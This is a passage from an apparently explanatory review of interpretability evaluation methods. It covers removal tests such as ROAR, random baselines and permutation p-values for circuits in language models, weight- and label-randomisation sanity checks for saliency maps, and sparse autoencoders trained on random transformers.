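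*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily someone could exploit the weakness. It describes explanations of film reviews made with no access to the model beyond its predicted labels. With ten words per review, these explanations scored 83.7% accuracy on EVAL-X, too high for the test to flag them as encoded.

*Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes if the label still depends on *which* features it selected once the values of those features are known. L2X's pixels meet this definition, and so does the clue chosen with the true label. Puli and colleagues prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones, and they propose a score that does, STRIPE-X. They used it to test a language model's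 explanations of film reviews and found encoding, even though the prompt had asked for explanations without it.

### Processing a map without looking at the model

The shape of a mask can affect the score even when it reveals nothing about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show this by altering finished heatmaps without consulting the model. Let X be the image, A the heatmap, and Z the model together with the attribution method. If someone computes a new map Ã from A alone, perhaps with some random numbers, then

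I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Processing a heatmap without access to the model can't add information about the model. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. If two models give the same heatmap for an image, they also give the same blurred heatmap, so blurring can't reveal new differences between models, though it can erase existing ones. A test of how much information a heatmap contains about the model should therefore never score a heatmap higher after such processing.

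Song and colleagues construct a case in which ROAR does. An input has two features, x1 and x2, which are independent coin flips, and the label is x1. Z is 1 or 2 with equal probability and determines which feature the heatmap marks as important. The processing step replaces the scores (a1, a2) with (a1 + a2, a1 + a2 − 0.5). ROAR then removes the feature with the higher score:

| Heatmap | Scores | Feature removed | Retrained accuracy |
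|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Z = 1 | (2, 1) | x1 | 50% |
| Original, Z = 2 | (1, 2) | x2 | 100% |
| Processed, either Z | (3, 2.5) | x1 | 50% |

The original heatmap contains 1 bit of information, the exact value of Z, while the processed one is always the same and so contains none. Yet the processed heatmap scores better on ROAR, where lower accuracy is better, because average accuracy drops from 75% to 50%.

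The example works because the processing always puts x1 first, and x1 happens to carry the label. It proves that useless processing can improve the score, but ordinary processing might rarely do so. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether blurring real heatmaps has the same effect.

### Scattered pixels, solid blocks and blurred maps

They first compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used the model or the contents of the photograph. The table shows accuracy after retraining:

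| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so when half of them are removed at random, every part of the bird remains partly visible, but a block of the same area can hide the whole head. Removing a random 10% of pixels as a block did more damage than removing a random 70% as scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues used scattered pixels for their random baseline, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have beaten it partly because of the shape of the regions they removed.

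Blurring a heatmap makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. Song and colleagues applied two filters to nine kinds of heatmap, on three image datasets and at three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons per filter. The Gaussian filter averages each score with those nearby, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest one in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. Under ROAR, max-pooling improved the mean score in 74 comparisons and the Gaussian filter in 76. Under ROAD, max-pooling improved it in 76 and the Gaussian filter in 78. ROAD fills in the removed pixels, which hides the outline of a missing block but can't restore what was inside it.

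These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and many of the differences were small. The comparisons also reuse the same images and heatmaps, so they provide less evidence than 81 independent experiments would. The filters helped most on the bird photographs. They had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse.

Song and colleagues also measured each heatmap's *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for smooth maps. Before any blurring, methods with smoother heatmaps scored better on ROAR, and a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

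### A blurred map can still be right

The correlation may arise because ROAR favours smooth heatmaps, or because the methods that produce smooth heatmaps are also better at finding what the network uses. The filter experiment supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. A network that recognises birds by their heads relies on a connected region, so a faithful heatmap of it should be smooth.

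Blurring can correct a ranking. Suppose a network uses the first three of six pixels in a row, and a noisy method gives the six the scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Its top three are pixels 1, 3 and 6, so one is wrong. Averaging each score with its immediate neighbours gives 0.60, 0.67, 0.37, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.25, and the top three are now pixels 1, 2 and 3. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the blurred scores contain no new information about the network and only put the existing information in a more useful order. A better ROAR score after blurring could therefore mean that the filter removed noise, or merely that it produced a shape that does more damage when removed.

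Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had already run into this ambiguity in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. In their ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth heatmaps did slightly better than their own, more detailed method. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred their own heatmaps, the gap closed. They still concluded that all these methods find important features, because three others, including integrated gradients, hardly lowered accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Blur can easily explain the small gap between the smooth and detailed methods, but the larger gap between these methods and the other three could also reflect a real difference in quality.

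### Separating shape from content

An evaluator can test the effect of smoothness by blurring every method's heatmaps with the same filter, at several strengths, and repeating the comparison. If one method leads only before blurring, its lead probably came from smoother masks. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting total variation next to each ROAR score.

To test whether a heatmap marks the right place, the evaluator needs to compare its masks with random masks of the same shape, because equal blurring doesn't show this. They can get random masks by giving each image the mask of another image, which keeps the area and outline of the masks but breaks their connection to what the image shows. Swapping masks only within a class also preserves whatever the outline reveals about the class, so mask leakage affects both sides of the comparison. Photographers tend to put the object in the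 centre, so swapped masks may still cover it, and a small difference in score can understate how good the heatmap is.

A method's measured advantage over random removal can depend almost entirely on the shape of the random mask. Suppose a method marks one solid region in each bird photograph, and a model retrained without the half of the pixels it ranks highest reaches 27% accuracy. Removing scattered random pixels instead leaves accuracy at 70.99%, so the method appears 44 points better than random. Removing a random block leaves it at 28.15%, which reduces the lead to about one point.

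## Compare with removing parts at random

When Huang ablated the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small, the log-probability of the correct word fell by 0.412 on average. For comparison, Huang also ablated five heads drawn at random, repeating the draw 1,000 times. The average effect was 0.029, and 95% of the draws had an effect below 0.113. This comparison also partly accounts for damage from the replacement value, because setting random heads to zero gives the network unusual activations too.

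A *random baseline* repeats the test on the same number of parts chosen at random, preferably of the same kind. The result depends on how closely these parts resemble the ones the method chose, as it did with the random blocks of pixels in Song and colleagues' bird photographs.

A random baseline doesn't correct for double dipping. Ten heads chosen because they had the largest measured effects on a set of prompts will beat any random ten on those same prompts, even if none of them matters, so Huang made the comparison on held-out prompts. A random baseline also doesn't help when the method and the test measure the same quantity, as occlusion and the first step of a deletion curve do.

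### Which random parts to use

The easiest baseline is a random set with the same number of parts, and several recent papers use no stricter one. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections, then replaced each circuit with a random one of the same size. The random circuits scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours the agent hadn't seen in training. Khadka also ablated each circuit and checked whether it contained the components that earlier researchers had named. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, keeping only a random circuit didn't restore the behaviour, and ablating one did much less damage than ablating the discovered circuit. At the size where the discovered circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than the random ones across the four models.

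A stricter baseline also matches the layer and the type of component. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, whose output is available to every later layer, so ablating almost any head there might do more harm than ablating one near the end. Random heads from the same layers had an average effect of 0.051, compared with 0.029 for heads from anywhere, but this was still far below 0.412. Huang drew the replacements without repeats and left out the five chosen heads, so that no head counted twice and no chosen head served as a control. Huang calculated all these averages from the separate effects of the 144 heads, which required no extra runs of the model but doesn't show what happens when five heads are ablated together.

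Components also differ in how much they add to the residual stream, and removing a large contribution may do damage whatever it contains. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that ablating one head in the language model Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating heads with similar activation sizes. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the comparison heads instead had similarly sized output weights, which turn a head's result into its contribution to the residual stream. Most of this head's apparent importance may therefore come from the size of its output weights. But matching on output weight size can also hide a real effect, since large output weights may be how the head performs its function.

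Sometimes a researcher can test the rival explanation directly. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked its attention heads in 12 ways by how much each head attended to the relevant part of a picture, and took the top 100 heads from each ranking. When they stopped one of these sets from attending to the picture, the probability of the right answer fell by about 0.126. Random heads from the same layers had an average effect of −0.001. The 100 heads that attended most to images in general scored −0.002, so high attention to images doesn't explain why the chosen heads mattered. Kadir and Sonntag also tested sets likely to do general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads, and none scored above 0.025.

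For circuits made of connections, the random set should also form connected paths from the input to the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. But the researchers drew the connections independently from the whole model, so they didn't necessarily form paths. In the largest model, the circuits contained 2.8% of the connections on average. The usual mechanism for copying a repeated sequence includes a path of three connections, from the input to one head, then to a second head, then to the output. A random 2.8% of the connections contains any particular path of this length with a probability of 0.028³, or about 1 in 46,000. Almost any circuit that can do the task at all would therefore beat such sets.

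Losing to this baseline is much more informative. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain how a Llama model with about a billion weights answers a single exam question. On astronomy questions, a standard attribution method did better than random selection only when it kept about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 connections. Wu and Barez blamed the method rather than concluding that such questions need a quarter of the model, because another search method they developed recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an exam question with 1.3% of the connections.

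The hardest baseline to beat is removing the parts ranked just below the cut, such as heads 101 to 200 when the researcher chose the top 100. If removing the chosen parts has a larger effect, the ranking separates important parts from less important ones near the cut. A tie doesn't necessarily count against the ranking, because the cut is often arbitrary. When Kadir and Sonntag extended one of their sets from 100 heads to 160, its effect grew from 0.116 to 0.160, so some heads below the original cut probably mattered too.

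### Calculating a p-value

Suppose a researcher tests K random sets, and b of them do at least as well as the chosen set. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + K)

With 100 random sets, none of which match the chosen one, p = 1/101, or about 0.0099.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. If the chosen set is no better than a random one, it is equally likely to finish in any of the 101 places, so it has a 1/101 chance of coming first. The simpler formula b/K would give a p-value of zero for first place. It also produces too many false alarms. With 20 random sets, b/K is at or below 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by luck 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

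The formula treats the chosen set as one more draw from the same pool as the random sets. This isn't strictly true when the random draws exclude the chosen parts, as in Huang's layer-matched baseline, so p is only approximate in that case.

The number of random sets limits how small p can be. With a single random set, it can't be lower than 0.5. Kadir and Sonntag note that two other 2026 papers on visual heads each used only one random set. Their second test shows how misleading this can be. They forced the chosen heads to look at one picture in a grid of four and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84. One chosen set scored 0.148, while its 20 random sets averaged 0.147. None of the 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its random sets on this test, although some were clearly better on the necessity test. A pilot study suggested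 that weaker steering might distinguish some of them from random heads.

A single random draw can also make a good result look bad. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating one random set of heads from matching layers in Pythia-1B raised a score from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more random sets gave scores between 0.65% and 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Anyone who used only the first set would have greatly overestimated the effect of random ablation.

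More random sets are also needed when a researcher tests several circuits. Kadir and Sonntag had to correct for testing 12 sets of heads. With 20 random sets for each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which becomes 0.57 when multiplied by 12, so even a set that beat all 20 would not be significant. For two of the 12, they drew 250 random sets instead, and both beat all 250, giving each a corrected p-value of 12/251, or 0.048.

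*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. A circuit of six of the model's 16 attention heads scored 0.953 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and the full model scores 0.979. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well as the circuit, so p = 9/201, or 0.045. If the same 4% holds across all 8,008 possible sets of six heads, about 320 would do at least as well. The paper accepts that its circuit is better than typical sets of this size but not uniquely so. The comparison may also favour the circuit, because the researchers chose the heads by setting each one to zero and then used zeros again in the test.

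The same example shows why it is safer to count how many random sets the circuit beats than to use their standard deviation. The circuit beat 96% of the random sets, but it looks ordinary when measured in standard deviations. It was only 0.67 standard deviations above their average of 0.869, because a few very bad sets had raised the standard deviation to 0.125.

### The first formal tests of circuits

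Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these comparisons into a suite of statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from Tracr, a program that builds transformers to carry out a given algorithm, so the correct circuits were known. One of these reverses a sequence, and the other calculates what proportion of the symbols so far are an x. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

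- *Names* is Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small.
- *Greater-than*, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
- *Induction* continues a repeated sequence in a two-layer model.
- *Docstring* predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer model.

Two of the tests use random circuits. The *sufficiency test* checks whether the circuit alone comes closer to the full model's performance than random circuits do. The *partial-necessity test* checks whether ablating the circuit changes the model's performance more than ablating a random one does. For each test, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by combining random walks from the input to the output until each circuit had enough connections. These circuits are harder to beat than the scattered connections that Bayat Makou and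 colleagues used, because every connection belongs to a complete path.

A circuit passed only if there was evidence, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. It had to win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% of random circuits would win 95 or more about 6% of the time by chance.

The other three tests check whether the circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

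- *Equivalence*: the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points on either side of 50%.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of the remaining model should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: every connection should matter. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its connections, repeating this at least 1,000 times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the claim that removing it has a larger effect than 90% of these removals.

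Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The table gives the results for the other four. The fifth column shows the size, as a share of the full model, of the random circuits that each circuit still beat. The last column shows whether ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits with | More harmful to ablate than random circuits |
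|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Yes |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Yes |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Yes |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 30% of the model | No |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The main text counts it as a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections had significant effects.

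None of the four circuits came close to equivalence. The names circuit did better than the full model on 24% of inputs, and the others did on 3% to 10%. Passing this test or the independence test would also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes if the test detects no problem. A poor circuit could pass if there is too little data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

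The names and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model, but this is less impressive than it looks, because removing a random tenth of a model will usually remove something important. If a task needs 50 particular connections and each has a 90% chance of being kept, all 50 will be kept only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues use this reasoning to make the sharper prediction that, if a circuit is correct, a random circuit should do as well only when it happens to contain the whole circuit. The induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the docstring circuit, although the two looked similar in the plain comparison with random circuits.

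For the partial-necessity test, when Shi and colleagues drew random circuits only from the connections outside the circuit, all four circuits passed. When they drew from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed. Leaving out the circuit's own connections makes the test easier, because the random circuits can't contain any of the parts that are supposed to matter. Passing that version shows that the circuit's connections matter more than the others. Drawing from the whole model tests whether ablating the circuit is unusually harmful for a set of that size.

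Shi and colleagues also removed connections from the circuits, starting with those that seemed to matter least. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the names circuit with little effect on faithfulness, even though both circuits had outperformed random circuits many times their size.

### When ablating everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues found that for the names and greater-than circuits, ablating the whole model did less harm than ablating the circuit alone. This seems impossible, because ablating the whole model also ablates the circuit.

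The replacement values probably explain it. In these experiments, Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, such as one with different names. Replacing every activation is the same as running the model on the other sentence, so the model has no information about Mary and John and its preference between them should be close to zero. Replacing only the circuit's activations mixes activations from the two sentences, and the rest of the model may push towards the wrong name.

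Suppose the full model scores the right name 3.5 higher than the wrong one, replacing everything lowers this difference to 0, and replacing only the circuit lowers it to −1. The test measures how far each replacement moves the difference from 3.5, which is 3.5 for replacing everything and 4.5 for replacing only the circuit. On Arora and colleagues' completeness measure, where the ideal is 0, the circuit would get −1/3.5, or −0.29. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, keeps such negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, because they show that an ablation lowered the difference below that of the fully replaced model.

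The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros, which fits this explanation because zeros don't introduce a second sentence. They concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. Comparing that damage with the result of replacing everything would show when ablating the circuit does more damage than replacing everything does.

### A circuit can beat random sets and still be one of many

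If a circuit beats well-matched random sets on held-out data, its performance depends on which parts were chosen, not just on how many there are and which layers they come from. The circuit may still be incomplete. For example, the greater-than circuit beat random circuits containing 90% of the model, but after ablating it, Shi and colleagues could still detect a relationship between the remaining model's scores and the full model's.

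Beating random sets doesn't show that a circuit is the only one, either. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search in the largest model with fresh prompts of the same kind, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. The circuits did about equally well on each other's prompts, and all of them beat every random set. A researcher who ran the search once couldn't have learned from the random baseline that most of the connections could change with new prompts.

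One way to look for alternatives is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports such a test in GPT-2. The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.86. After the researchers removed its 20 top-ranked connections, the best circuit the search found in the rest of the model reached only 0.02. This is good evidence against a separate backup circuit that the same search could have found, but it doesn't rule out circuits that share those 20 connections and differ elsewhere.

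Comparing circuits with random sets also can't show which of several good circuits is best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method produced from different random starting points. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on held-out behaviour. Both circuits in such a pair could easily beat every random set.

Finally, the test evaluates the list of parts, not the description of what they do. If two researchers picked the same five heads, and one claimed that they copy words while the other claimed that they detect repetition, both would report the same p-value. Removing Huang's heads had a larger effect than removing any of the 1,000 random sets or the 1,000 layer-matched ones, but this didn't show that the heads were specialised for copying.

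## Randomise the model, the labels or the tool

Huang's random baseline changed which attention heads the test removed, but not the model. Researchers can also keep the method fixed and replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network learned. An explanation of what it learned should then change. If the explanation stays the same, it must come from something else, such as the input or the attribution method itself.

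### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for heatmaps. The first randomises the weights:

1. Compute a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. Compute a new heatmap for the same image.
3. Move down one layer at a time, randomising each layer and computing another heatmap, until no trained weights remain.
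4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights everywhere else, which shows which layers a heatmap depends on.

In the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until accuracy on these images passed 95%, which a network can reach only by memorising them. The network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance. The researcher then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap of a medical scan looks the same after random diagnoses replace the real ones, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that some later researchers shuffled only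 some of the labels.

Adebayo and colleagues used a large network for ImageNet photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the scores in the two heatmaps;
- the same correlation after dropping the plus and minus signs;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, the variation and the pattern of small patches;
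- a correlation based on the directions of the edges in each heatmap.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

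Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the measures that ignore signs stayed high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking at the heatmap could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

### Why a random network can give a convincing heatmap

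Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the pixel's value, or more exactly by its difference from a baseline such as black. The pixel values don't depend on the network. In this example, four pixels keep their values while the slopes change:

| Pixel value | Slope, trained | Slope, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
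| 5 | −1 | 2 | −5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

If we ignore the signs of the scores, the pixels rank in the same order before and after randomisation, so the correlation is 1. It falls to 0.2 if we keep the signs. The bright pixels get large scores from both networks because they are bright.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured this effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. As they randomised an image classifier from the top down, SSIM was about half as high without the multiplication. In the same test on BERT, a text model, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over this list lets positive and negative scores cancel. The same method can therefore fail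 the test on images and pass it on text.

Adebayo and colleagues found a different problem with guided backpropagation. Its heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which ignores the network, as Hooker and colleagues' Sobel filter did. People recognise objects by their outlines, so a picture of the outlines looks like a sensible explanation of why a network classified an image as a bird.

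Even a very simple untrained network can produce a heatmap that shows edges. Suppose the network slides one random 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The slope at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby filter positions gave positive results. Within a uniform area, the same positions do so around every pixel, so the slope is constant, but this pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

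### The right answer may be the same for both networks

A saliency method that depends on the network can still produce similar heatmaps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. Both networks therefore have only the digit to respond to, and a good method should highlight it for both. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it affects both the trained model and the images used for testing.

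They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, if anything. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair according to the photograph that belonged to a chosen group of five classes.

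In the paired photographs, the trained network's heatmaps marked only the photograph that determined the label, while a random network's marked both. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both showed this difference, so both methods passed. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps, which viewers can misjudge, but these have a known right answer. They show that guided backpropagation responds to training at least sometimes. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be "too weak" to separate the existing methods.

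Their result doesn't resolve the problem with guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs. If its heatmap of a bird is the same for a trained network and a network with random weights, the heatmap may well be right, but the researcher can't use it to learn what training changed.

### Similarity measures disagree, and noise beats them

The verdict also depends on how the researcher measures similarity. In each of these cases, researchers applied several measures to the same heatmaps after randomising weights:

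| Source | Heatmaps | Measure that suggests little change | Measure that suggests a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokhlikyan and colleagues | Integrated gradients on photographs | SSIM, well above zero | Signed rank correlation, near 0 |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation | Rank correlation, about 1.00 | SSIM, about 0.45 to 0.56 |
| *qZACH-ViT* | Heatmaps built into a medical image classifier | Cosine similarity, 0.963 | Overlap of the top tenth, 0.109 |

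SSIM is higher than rank correlation in one of the first two rows and lower in the other. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers, so some similarity was to be expected. In the third row, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) attributes the high cosine similarity to the smoothness of the heatmaps. Two smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. The overlap between the top-ranked patches in the paper's heatmaps was close to the 10% expected by chance.

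*qZACH-ViT* also found nearly unchanged cosines for RISE, one of the methods that did well on the paper's removal tests, so it treats those results cautiously. This seems reasonable, but RISE's ranking of patches did change, so the randomisation result is ambiguous too.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more serious flaw. One factor in SSIM is

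(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. The slopes of deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so plain gradients may owe some of their good results to this.

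Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because the randomisation test and an ablation test ranked methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order on the randomisation test. None of these methods gets its scores by blurring regions, so this ablation test isn't circular in the way an ablation test of occlusion is. But it showed only that blurring the marked regions lowers the probability, which could also happen if an edge-like heatmap covered the object by chance.

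### Starting from the top leaves much of the network intact

Randomising a model's top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass in an image, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap must still show the patch as unimportant after the randomisation.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size, and the weights leading to the next layer are random. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive. So the regions that excite the lower layers most will usually dominate the heatmap, whatever the random weights are.

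Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate heatmap shouldn't have changed much either.

They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They advise using the test to check whether the explanation changes at all, and not to rank the methods that pass by how much their heatmaps change.

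### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions. The first, *Smooth MPRT*, averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that makes heatmaps look dissimilar. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that no trained layer feeds the random ones. Gradient methods did worse after the averaging, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore explains part of the original ranking, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

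The second revision, *Efficient MPRT*, drops the similarity measure. It sorts the scores in a heatmap into bins and computes their entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many:

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

If the trained network's scores fill 4 bins equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If the fully randomised network's scores fill 8 bins equally, the entropy is 3 bits, and the test score is 0.5. A random number generator gets about zero because its output is equally disordered both times, and so does an edge detector. But a good method can also score zero if it marks 10 pixels for the trained network and 10 completely different pixels for the random one, because the heatmap changes without changing its entropy.

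Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method ranked first on all four, and no method's heatmaps became as disordered as random scores, even when the network's weights were fully random.

Other recent papers vary the order of randomisation or add controls. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, and found low correlations after the first layer in all three cases. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both revisions to Grad-CAM and got values at or near zero whatever the network's accuracy. The paper calls these measures unsuitable for Grad-CAM, citing a suspected problem with noise, although such low similarity would be an excellent result on the original test if taken at face value.

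*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of a weather-forecasting model, has the most useful control. It compares the trained model's heatmaps with those of five randomised models, and the randomised models' heatmaps with each other. With integrated gradients, the trained model's heatmaps were always less similar to the randomised models' heatmaps than those were to one another. This held for a hurricane forecast, 50 random targets and the 50 targets with the largest errors.

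This comparison addresses several of the earlier objections. Input structure that makes all heatmaps alike raises both similarities, and a method that produces noise leaves both near zero, so neither should create a gap between them. A gap should appear only if the method's heatmaps change with training. The comparison can still miss a good method when the trained and random networks actually respond to the same part of the input.

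### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same idea applies to tools that look for concepts inside a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction, and most of the numbers z are zero on any given input. The *encoder* computes the z values and the *decoder* holds the directions. A z and its direction together are called a *latent*. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept the model uses.

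To evaluate latents in bulk, researchers have a language model read passages where each latent is active and write a description of it, such as "legal terms". The latent's *auto-interpretability score* measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where else the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. One kind of copy had weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones, a second also kept the trained word representations, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word.

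The autoencoders on random models often scored similarly to those on trained models, while the control scored near chance. Descriptions of latents from a random model were therefore often about as accurate as those from a trained one.

These descriptions may be correct. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, and a latent that responds to the word "dog" exists there too. Heap and colleagues show with toy data that if an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by random weights produces another sum of a few directions, so the autoencoder still has structure to find. A high score therefore doesn't show that the latent stands for something the model learned.

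Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured the entropy of the words on which each latent was active. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract latents, but it stayed low in random models because most latents responded to only one or a few words.

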